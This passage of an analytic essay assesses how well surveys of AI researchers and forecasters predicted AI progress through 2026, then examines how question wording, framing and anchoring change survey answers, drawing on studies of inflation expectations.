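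He judged that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. These errors offset each other in the total, so the "just right" verdict is compatible with the argument in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The largest miss so far is on a task that Grace and colleagues added in 2023. People give an AI a list of mathematical questions that have been open for a long time, and it has to answer one of them with no further human help. Examples include the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. When the team asked again in December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would manage this was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost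 everyone underestimated it*.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The ESPAI task would have accepted any long-standing problem on the list. In October, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. This is close to what the task literally describes.

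A median of 2054 allows for earlier dates, but it suggests that success by 2026 was unlikely. If the chance of success had been the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026.

In 2025, LEAP's panelists answered an easier version of the question, which asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites these figures as an example of how little consensus there was.

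The median forecast from 17 people on the forecasting website Metaculus was December 2035 for a stricter version of the question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). This version requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so journal delays alone could add years. Todd, who sits on LEAP's panel, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

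Todd says his own forecast was wrong because he expected a gap between hard problems with known answers, which AI was already solving, and problems that need a new idea. Many ESPAI respondents probably made the same assumption.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. For AI, it lists the probability that each group had given to what then happened, so a higher figure is better:

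| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result is the clearest of the four because human competitors set the standard. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points in 2025, enough for gold, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. The best AI result a year earlier was 28 points, enough for silver.

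Subject experts were more accurate than superforecasters in these four rows, but less accurate on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 4.50 and the median expert 3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so some of their advantage on AI may come from optimism about their own field and not from better information.

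Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a comparison sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

### A survey of people who expect AI soon

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers around the end of 2024 to forecast AI's progress over the following year, and 421 replied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Most respondents had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. They are a very different group from ESPAI's respondents, whose combined forecast for HLMI in 2023 was 2047.

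| Measure | Level when the survey was open | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
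| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in billions of dollars | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Groups of forecasters have overestimated scores on few other AI benchmarks. Some respondents had reasoned that scores usually rise quickly to about 90% once they pass the halfway mark. The figures in the second column include results for the o3 model, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open, so people who answered early had seen lower scores.

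The AI Digest also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents had doubted that a language model could give much help to someone with only basic training in biology. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

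### LEAP's first results

Most of LEAP's questions are still open. Todd scored the ones that he could, including his own answers.

- **FrontierMath.** In 2025 Todd forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- **LiveCodeBench Pro.** For this set of competitive programming problems he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% a year early.
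- **Work.** Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of 90 billion dollars a year by the end of 2026. By July the rate was already 100 billion.

The AI Digest's readers predicted the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, more than half a year before LEAP's experts forecast lower scores for a date twelve months later. The experts did worse despite having newer information.

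In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP to forecast the 80% time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes four times out of five. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026 the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's forecast and about twenty minutes short of the experts'. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought AI was on track to reach it.

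### Which groups came closest?

According to Todd, the public and superforecasters underestimated AI progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The 2022 tournament supports ranking experts above superforecasters on AI. LEAP's time-horizon question doesn't, because the superforecasters' median was six minutes higher than the experts'. Superforecasters usually start from how rarely things change, which works well in politics but badly for a quantity that doubles every few months, though they may have adjusted by now.

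Company leaders' predictions need careful reading, because the leaders choose what to predict and reporters choose what to repeat. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, five of which it had settled by September 2026. Only the prediction of the Olympiad gold came true. The four that failed include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's own code in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Anthropic therefore reached Amodei's figure about nine months after his deadline, but there is no good evidence that it is true of code in general.

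This fits Todd's rule of thumb that something a company leader says will happen in six months will probably take six to eighteen. The rule works for products the leader's own company is building, but there is much less evidence about broader predictions. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That prediction still has a year to run.

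*AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in 2025, has also done well. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. But its figure for the leading company's annual revenue in September 2026 was 38 billion dollars, below Anthropic's actual rate of about 65 billion.

### Abilities and economic effects

Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy have erred in both directions. Nearly everyone underestimated revenue. The forecasts of the AI Digest's respondents, who expected faster progress than almost any other group, were too low by half. Most forecasters correctly said that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by 2026. People who expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025 were too early, and so were those who expected Americans to become alarmed. The AI Digest's median forecast for public concern was 2%, about three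 times the outcome.

Revenue can rise quickly because it only takes customers who are willing to pay, but employment changes more slowly because firms have to reorganise first. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which programmers with AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it all. The same page relays a report that OpenAI, one of the industry's two largest companies, was running 20 billion dollars below its earlier revenue projections, in a year when forecasters underestimated the industry's total revenue.

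ESPAI's definitions of HLMI and FAOL are about feasibility, so the record of forecasts about AI abilities is more relevant to them than the record of forecasts about jobs. Both records matter to anyone who uses an HLMI date to plan for unemployment, and on jobs the cautious forecasters have been right so far.

### Did the forecasters beat a trend line?

AI surveys can be tested much as economists test a sentiment index, by checking whether the answers improve on extending the recent trend. Of these exercises, only the 2022 tournament has a direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat continuing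 the trend.

The test covered all 38 questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on those. AI benchmarks are harder to forecast by extending a trend, because the trend changed. OpenAI released the first models trained to reason step by step in September 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best models' score on it has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. A forecaster in early 2025 had to decide whether the faster pace would last. Todd writes that his forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends, and that the faster one continued.

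LEAP's time-horizon question shows the same choice in numbers. If a time horizon $H_0$ doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

The panel started from a time horizon of 1.5 hours, with about 8.4 months to go. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but noted that the pace in 2024 looked more like every four months. Doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and doubling every four gives 6.4. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, which matches the older, slower trend, though the experts may have reached that number by other reasoning. Todd's forecast of six hours was close to the newer trend.

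Extrapolating from trends has also produced forecasts that were too low. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about 6.4 billion dollars. Many of the AI Digest's respondents assumed growth of two to three times a year, which gives at most 19 billion for the end of 2025. The actual figure for the two companies and xAI was 30.4 billion. On Cybench, by contrast, some respondents ignored the trend because the problems looked hard, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason the median forecast was too low.

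Surveys are more useful where there is no trend to extend. In 2016, researchers had no trend to extend for writing a history essay or folding laundry, but their ordering of the 32 tasks was clearly better than chance. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, which covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with a number or date as the answer, found that Metaculus forecasters also beat naive baselines on AI questions. But no survey of AI forecasts has yet clearly beaten a well-chosen trend line, which is harder to beat than a naive baseline.

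### How much does this record say about HLMI dates?

A dozen forecasts that were too slow don't show that 2047 is too late as well, because the misses aren't a dozen separate pieces of evidence. MATH, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the Olympiad and the unsolved problems all test reasoning with checkable answers, and much of the unexpected progress came from one advance, training models to reason step by step. A forecaster who didn't foresee that advance would have predicted slower progress than occurred on nearly all of them.

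Benchmarks also measure less than their names suggest. The *AI Index Report* cites a review that found 42% of the questions in a popular set of school math problems invalid. It notes that in a test of reading analog clocks, the best model got only about half right, at a time when AI could win Olympiad gold.

HLMI covers *every* task, so it arrives only when AI masters the last of them. If $T_1, \dots, T_n$ are the dates at which AI masters each task, then

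$$T_{\text{HLMI}} = \max(T_1, \dots, T_n)$$

Mathematics came 28 years before its median date, but this changes the forecast for when AI will be able to do every task only if mathematics was expected to be among the last tasks, or if its early arrival brings the others forward. In 2023, Levermore found that robotics was behind the 2016 forecasts, and physical work is a likely candidate for the slowest task.

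One reason to think the mathematics result matters more than this is that, in the 2023 wave, the researchers' combined date for solving a long-unsolved problem was later than their date for HLMI itself. They thought it was among the hardest tasks on the list, and it happened within three years. They may have been wrong only about mathematics. But if they were wrong more generally about which abilities are far away, their HLMI date deserves less trust and could be either too early or too late.

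AI that can do research may also speed up work on everything else, including robots. Grace and colleagues asked about a version of this argument in which AI systems do nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years as a result. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. If it is correct, early success in mathematics and coding will bring forward even the slowest tasks, so the surveys' errors on those two subjects are a reason to expect HLMI sooner.

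So far there is no sign that people who are good at short-term questions also have better long-term views. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions barely correlated with the probabilities participants gave to various catastrophes by 2100. Among the AI Digest's respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament's experts gave a median date of 2046 for advanced AI and the superforecasters 2060. The experts did better on the AI questions, but the climate results are a reason not to trust the more optimistic group on that basis alone.

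The record is therefore fairly strong evidence that forecasters were too slow on mathematics and coding from 2022 to 2026, but weak evidence that HLMI will come before 2047. It is even weaker evidence that FAOL will come before 2116, because that date depends on occupations such as surgeon that none of the resolved questions cover. Another mathematics benchmark would add little. Results on ESPAI's physical tasks, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee or wiring a new house from a one-sentence instruction, would be more informative.

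## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

ESPAI's dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL come from the same pool of researchers, surveyed in the same month. Grace's team randomly assigned researchers to the two questions, so the 69-year gap comes from the questions rather than the respondents. Survey researchers call such a gap a framing effect if the two wordings ought to mean the same thing. Economists have run cleaner experiments on framing effects than AI forecasters have, and they can use official inflation figures to check which wording gave more accurate answers.

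### "Inflation" or "prices in general"

Michigan asks households about "prices in general", the Conference Board asks about "prices", and the New York Fed asks about "inflation". Survey designers usually recommend the plainer phrase, because people are less likely to skip questions they find easy. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, who studied decision-making at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with economists at the New York Fed to find out whether the choice matters.

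In *The effect of question wording on consumers' reported inflation expectations*, Bruine de Bruin, van der Klaauw and Topa (2012) randomly assigned respondents to questions about "inflation", "prices in general" or "prices you pay". Those asked about "inflation" gave lower answers that varied less. The other two phrases produced similar patterns, so many people seem to read "prices in general" as "the prices I pay". The results were the same for questions about past and future inflation.

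The New York Fed has also asked the same people both questions over time. From November 2007 a panel of former Michigan respondents answered them about every six weeks, as Bruine de Bruin, Potter and colleagues (2010) describe in *Improving Survey Measures of Household Inflation Expectations*. Petrol prices rose sharply in the summer of 2008 and then collapsed. The median answer about the "rate of inflation" was generally lower than the one about "prices in general", rose less during the spike and fell less after it. The middle half of the answers about the "rate of inflation" also covered a narrower range. People found that question somewhat harder, but the share who skipped it was less than one percentage point higher. Between May and July 2008, a quarter of the Michigan survey's own respondents expected "prices in general" to rise by 10% or more within a year, but consumer prices fell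 slightly.

A Dutch experiment gives the clearest numbers. In April 2014, as Bruine de Bruin, van der Klaauw and colleagues (2017) report in *Measuring expectations of inflation*, 1,391 members of a national panel answered one of the two questions, either on the web or to an interviewer at home. The researchers assigned both the wording and the setting at random. They then read or showed each person's answer back and offered a chance to change it. These are the final answers, in percent, with the average distance from actual Dutch inflation in 2014, which was 1.0%:

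| Wording | Setting | Median answer | Average distance from actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in general | Home interview | 1.5 | 1.42 |
| Prices in general | Web | 2.0 | 1.94 |
| Inflation | Home interview | 1.0 | 1.21 |
| Inflation | Web | 1.5 | 1.63 |

The wording and the presence of an interviewer each moved the median by half a percentage point, a quarter of the 2% inflation rate that many central banks aim for.

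The Dutch evidence for the wording effect is weaker than the table suggests. Rank-based tests detected the effect, but a comparison of averages did not, because a few people gave enormous numbers. On the web, the first answers about "inflation" had the higher average, 2.8% against 2.4%, until nearly one in ten of those respondents corrected themselves. In home interviews, 5% of people skipped the "inflation" question, and almost nobody skipped the other one. People who are unsure tend to give high answers, so leaving them out may have made the "inflation" wording look more accurate than it is. Bruine de Bruin and her co-authors also note that Dutch inflation was at a historic low, and that the wording may matter more when prices are moving fast, as they were in America in 2008.

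### What households thought the question meant

The New York Fed's project began with telephone interviews in which people explained how they understood the question. Some took "prices in general" to mean inflation, and others thought of what they paid for food and petrol. To measure how common each reading was, Bruine de Bruin, VanderKlaauw and colleagues (2010), in *Expectations of Inflation*, asked 299 Americans Michigan's question in the winter and spring of 2007–08. The median answer was 5% and the average 6.7%. When then asked what the question had been "asking for the most", about 40% said the prices Americans pay, 21% the prices they themselves pay, 17% changes in the cost of living, and only 15% the US inflation rate.

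People who had thought more about their own prices, or about how to cover their expenses, gave higher answers. Thinking about the US inflation rate made no detectable difference. The likely reason is that people remember big changes better than small ones, and rises better than falls, so someone trying to recall prices thinks of petrol and not of the phone bill that stayed the same. An earlier version of the three-wording study, *The Effect of Question Wording on Reported Expectations and Perceptions of Inflation* (2010), supports this. Answers about "prices in general" went up and down with expected prices for food and transport, which were rising quickly, but not with expected prices for housing, which were rising slowly.

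Real differences in what households pay can't explain the spread in answers. *Expectations of Inflation* cites an estimate that inflation rates differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points between demographic groups from 1995 to 2005. The misreading doesn't explain most of the spread either. People's answers correlated only weakly with thoughts about covering expenses (0.19) and about their own prices (0.11). People who did badly on a test of financial knowledge also gave higher answers. Together, these and other factors such as age, income and education explained only 15% of the variation.

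Economists mostly prefer "inflation", because that's what they want to forecast. Bruine de Bruin and her co-authors suggest that "prices in general" might still be the better question for predicting what people buy, since shoppers respond to the prices they notice. Wording can also change how answers relate to each other, not only their level. Mogilevskaja and Schmidt (2026) varied the questions about household *spending* in a German central bank survey of about 3,900 people, for example by asking about plans or past purchases, and over different periods. In some versions, people who expected higher inflation appeared to spend more on durable goods, and in others less. Differences in question wording may explain why earlier studies contradicted each other on this point.

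### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI's wording effects are far larger than half a percentage point. The combined 50% dates for HLMI, which covers every task, and FAOL, which covers every occupation, have been more than sixty years apart in each wave that Grace and colleagues compare:

| Wave | HLMI | FAOL | Years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
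| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

AI Impacts summed up the December 2024 wave as "sooner than we thought", but earlier dates don't necessarily close the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI date 13 years earlier, yet the two were still about 70 years apart.

The published dates come from fitted curves, which could in principle have created the gap or exaggerated it. The answers that people typed in settle this. In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski lists the median 2023 response to each question:

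| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The typical respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 50% chance of arriving within 70. Curve fitting and averaging widen that 50-year gap to 69 years, but most of the gap is already in the raw answers.

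### Naming a year or naming a probability

The same table shows the second effect. Researchers asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing typically said in 20 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30%, and gave 50% only when asked about 40 years. For a 10% chance, the answers were 5 years and 10 years, so asking for a probability doubled the estimated time in both cases. After curve fitting, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away for the people who named years and 34 for those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

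Someone who thinks HLMI is as likely as not within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked for the probability within 20 years, and "20 years" when asked how long until the probability reaches 50%. But Grace's team found that the first kind of question, with fixed years, produced later dates than the second, with fixed probabilities, in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The same pattern appears in narrower questions, such as one about the job of retail salesperson. The median answer to the fixed-years version was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of people given the fixed-probabilities version named 2043 or an earlier year for the same 50%.

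Nobody has shown why this happens. One possibility is that asking when the chance of HLMI will reach 90% partly implies that it will arrive, which leaves sceptics no easy way to express doubt. Some sceptics gave absurdly distant dates, and the mean answer for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years, against a median of 50. Doubt is easier to express when the question asks for a probability, and at least 15% of respondents put the chance of HLMI within ten years at zero. The years and percentages used in the questions may also pull answers towards them.

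### Why do tasks and occupations get different dates?

Perhaps respondents think the two definitions describe different events. An occupation may be more than a bundle of tasks, since a surgeon also decides which operation to do, reassures the family and takes the blame. But HLMI requires machines that can do *every* task, including deciding which operation to do, and once they can, it's hard to name an occupation they can't do. FAOL's definition is also slightly easier to meet, because it only requires that somebody could build the machines, while HLMI requires machines that can already do the work. Taken literally, the definitions imply that FAOL should come at the same time as HLMI or a little before it.

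Respondents may not have taken the wording literally. "Task" suggests something short with a clear result, like translating a text or folding laundry, which ESPAI lists elsewhere. A researcher with such examples in mind is answering about a long list of small jobs, just as the Michigan respondent who thinks of petrol is answering about petrol prices. This would explain the direction of the gap. ESPAI's organisers had people talk through the questions before launch, but a direct test would be to ask respondents afterwards what they thought the question meant, as Bruine de Bruin did.

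The second explanation is the order of the questions. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could fully take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just answered 2110 for that occupation can hardly answer 2047 for all occupations. Respondents who got the HLMI question had no such prompt and may not have thought about the hardest task. I expect this to matter a lot, because both milestones are reached only when machines can do even the hardest task or occupation.

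Third, only the HLMI questions began by telling people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents were free to allow for a war, a depression or a ban on AI research. It is possible to work out roughly how much disruption they would have had to expect. Suppose that the two events are otherwise the same, and that a disruption with probability $d$ would prevent either of them. Then

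$$F_{\text{FAOL}}(t) = (1-d)\,F_{\text{HLMI}}(t)$$

where $F(t)$ is the chance of arrival within $t$ years. For 20 years, the median answers were 2% and 30%, so $1-d$ is about 0.07 and $d$ about 93%. Respondents would have had to be almost certain that something would derail science within two decades. The two medians come from different people, so the sum is crude, but no sensible correction brings 93% down to a believable figure. A more ordinary guess of 10% would lower the 30% to 27%.

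The disruption clause is therefore at most a minor cause of the gap, and a real difference between the events is unlikely to be a large one. The remaining explanations are the order of the questions and what respondents picture when they read the words, and ESPAI's design can't separate the two. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. A future wave could easily test this by asking some people about FAOL with no warm-up questions and giving others the occupation questions before HLMI.

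### Which wording is more accurate?

The Dutch statisticians could settle this for households within a year. Nobody can do that for HLMI and FAOL, but ESPAI's smaller milestones allow a partial test of the two ways of asking about time. Grace's team also randomly assigned respondents to one of the two forms for the narrow tasks, so somebody could compare each group's forecasts with what AI has since achieved to see which group was more accurate.

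Levermore's check of the 2016 forecasts hints at how each wording would have scored. The combined forecasts did better than they would have with every milestone 1.5 times further away, and beat a version with every milestone 1.5 times nearer by a wider margin. If the two forms differ by a factor of two on narrow tasks, as they do on HLMI, each differs from the middle by a factor of about 1.4. Both would then probably have scored worse than the combined forecasts, with the later, fixed-years answers slightly ahead. This inference is rough, since the factor of two may not hold for every task.

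Since 2022, however, AI has passed most of the mathematics and coding milestones early, so the fixed-probabilities answers, which gave nearer dates, were probably more accurate for those. The 2023 survey will provide more evidence, because researchers gave 33 of ESPAI's 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Around 250 people answered on each task, which is enough to compare the two wordings fairly.

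Forecasts for tasks and occupations are harder to test against each other. AI researcher is the most promising case, because ESPAI asks about the whole occupation and about parts of it, such as replicating a machine-learning paper and fine-tuning a language model. If AI does the parts when forecast and the occupation takes decades longer, that would favour the people who answered about occupations. But people would first have to agree that an occupation had become automatable, and nobody can observe whether "machines could be built" to do it.

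ESPAI also contains a third estimate that uses neither definition. Grace's team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it, then projected the rest at the same pace. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. I wouldn't put much weight on this agreement. The projection assumes a constant pace, so it is too long if progress accelerates. It also covers only each person's own field, while HLMI depends on every field, including the slowest.

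### One date or two?

Adamczewski thinks AI Impacts should stop publishing separate dates for HLMI and FAOL, which he regards as two framings of one question. He proposes pooling all the answers, with equal weight for each definition, before calculating the group's forecast. His merged version of the 2023 results has a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These dates differ from the published ones partly because he also used the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean.

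His main argument is that one number will spread whatever the organisers do, and that if they offer two, readers will choose between them. He looked at the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of those gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that most readers have seen the HLMI date without learning that the same survey produced an FAOL date seven decades later.

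He also says the critics of merging are inconsistent. The published figures already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two. He argues that anyone who refuses on principle to combine wordings should publish those separately too, which would give four dates.

That's a fair point against a blanket rule, but the two cases differ. Everyone agrees that "the chance within 20 years" and "the year with a 50% chance" concern the same event, so averaging them is a reasonable way to cancel out errors in opposite directions. With HLMI and FAOL, respondents may have had two different events in mind, in which case the merged date of 2073 is not a forecast of either. Equal weighting is also arbitrary, because if the next survey added a third definition, the merged date would move even though no researcher had changed their mind. Merging would also hide the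 size of the wording effect, which is one of ESPAI's most useful findings. Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement.

Merging the answers also makes it hard to separate real disagreement from the effect of wording. In Adamczewski's combined results, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. Some of that range reflects differences of opinion, and some exists because half the weight went to people who were asked about occupations. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on this question undefined or unstable.

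It is better to print both dates every time, along with the wording of each question. Economists already do this with inflation surveys. Michigan reports expected price rises, the New York Fed reports expected inflation, and analysts compare each series with its own past. A newspaper with room for one sentence could say that AI researchers see an even chance of full automation by 2047 when asked about tasks, or by 2116 when asked about occupations.

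## Do numbers and examples shown in the question pull the answer?

Many questionnaires show people numbers before they answer, such as a list of ranges to choose from, last year's figure or an example of a small probability. Anchoring is the pull of these numbers on the answer. Psychologists demonstrated it with a number that was obviously irrelevant to the question.

### The wheel of fortune

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of their participants. They had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 among people who saw 10, and 45 among people who saw 65. The 20-point difference between the answers was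 about 36% of the 55-point difference between the numbers on the wheel. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number they have and adjust it, but stop too early. People can also work out the starting number themselves. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, some students had five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, and others had five seconds to estimate the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the first group and 512 for the second, because the first few multiplications give a larger number when the product starts from 8. The correct answer is 40,320.

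Anchoring has held up better than many findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a set of anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants and found larger effects than the original researchers had.

Numbers in a survey are rarely random, though. Last year's inflation rate is useful to anyone forecasting this year's, so people may move their answers towards it because they have learned something. Learning should improve their forecasts, but anchoring on an irrelevant number won't.

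### Answer ranges

The New York Fed's inflation question offers five ranges for rising prices (0–2%, 2–4%, 4–8%, 8–12% and 12% or more) and five matching ranges for falling prices. Respondents may take the list as a hint about which values are normal.

In *Response Scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed that the answer options in a question can affect the answer. They asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and 16% chose the top one. Another group's options started at "up to two and a half hours", and 38% chose a higher one.

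Ranges matter even more when people have to divide probability among them. Suppose somebody with no idea about inflation assigns a 10% probability to each of the New York Fed's ten ranges. Because the ranges are symmetrical around zero, the expected inflation rate is 0%. If the bank moved every boundary up by four percentage points, the same answer would imply 4%.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people assigning probabilities to a list of options start by giving each option an equal share and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

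Christoph Becker, Peter Duersch and Thomas Eife tested the effect on inflation forecasts in *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (2023) by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the scale. Shifting the ranges shifted the forecasts the same way, and compressing or widening the ranges made the forecasts narrower or wider. So if a bank uses the width of people's answers to measure uncertainty, its result depends partly on the scale it chose.

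Keeping the scale fixed avoids that problem but causes another. *Households' Probabilistic Inflation Expectations in High-Inflation Regimes* (2023), by the same three economists and Alexander Glas, examines the German central bank's household survey after inflation had risen sharply. Many people put much of their probability in the top range, which has no upper limit, so estimates of the inflation they expected became unreliable and moved away from the single numbers they gave elsewhere. A scale with more ranges for high inflation made the estimates more consistent with those numbers.

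The look of a scale can affect specialists' answers too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking medical experts on oesophageal cancer to mark several probabilities on one line, labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts seemed to space their marks so that they looked neat.

AI surveys use ranges too. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who attended a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. After the talk, the median attendee put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 70%, compared with 5% to 10% in ESPAI. Kestin and Soares list their use of ranges, where ESPAI asks for a number, as one possible reason for the difference. It is probably a minor one, since their respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and their question assumed that nobody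 would hold AI development back.

### Telling people the inflation rate

Economists separate learning from anchoring through information experiments, in which they tell a random part of the sample a fact and see how the answers change. Olivier Armantier, Scott Nelson and colleagues ran an early one on inflation, reported in *The Price Is Right* (2016). They asked Americans what inflation they expected, told some of them either how much food prices had risen over the past year or what professional forecasters expected, and then asked everyone again. People moved towards the figure they saw and disagreed less with one another.

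A sensible person would combine the figure with what they already believed:

$$\text{new answer} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{old answer} + \alpha\times\text{figure shown}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

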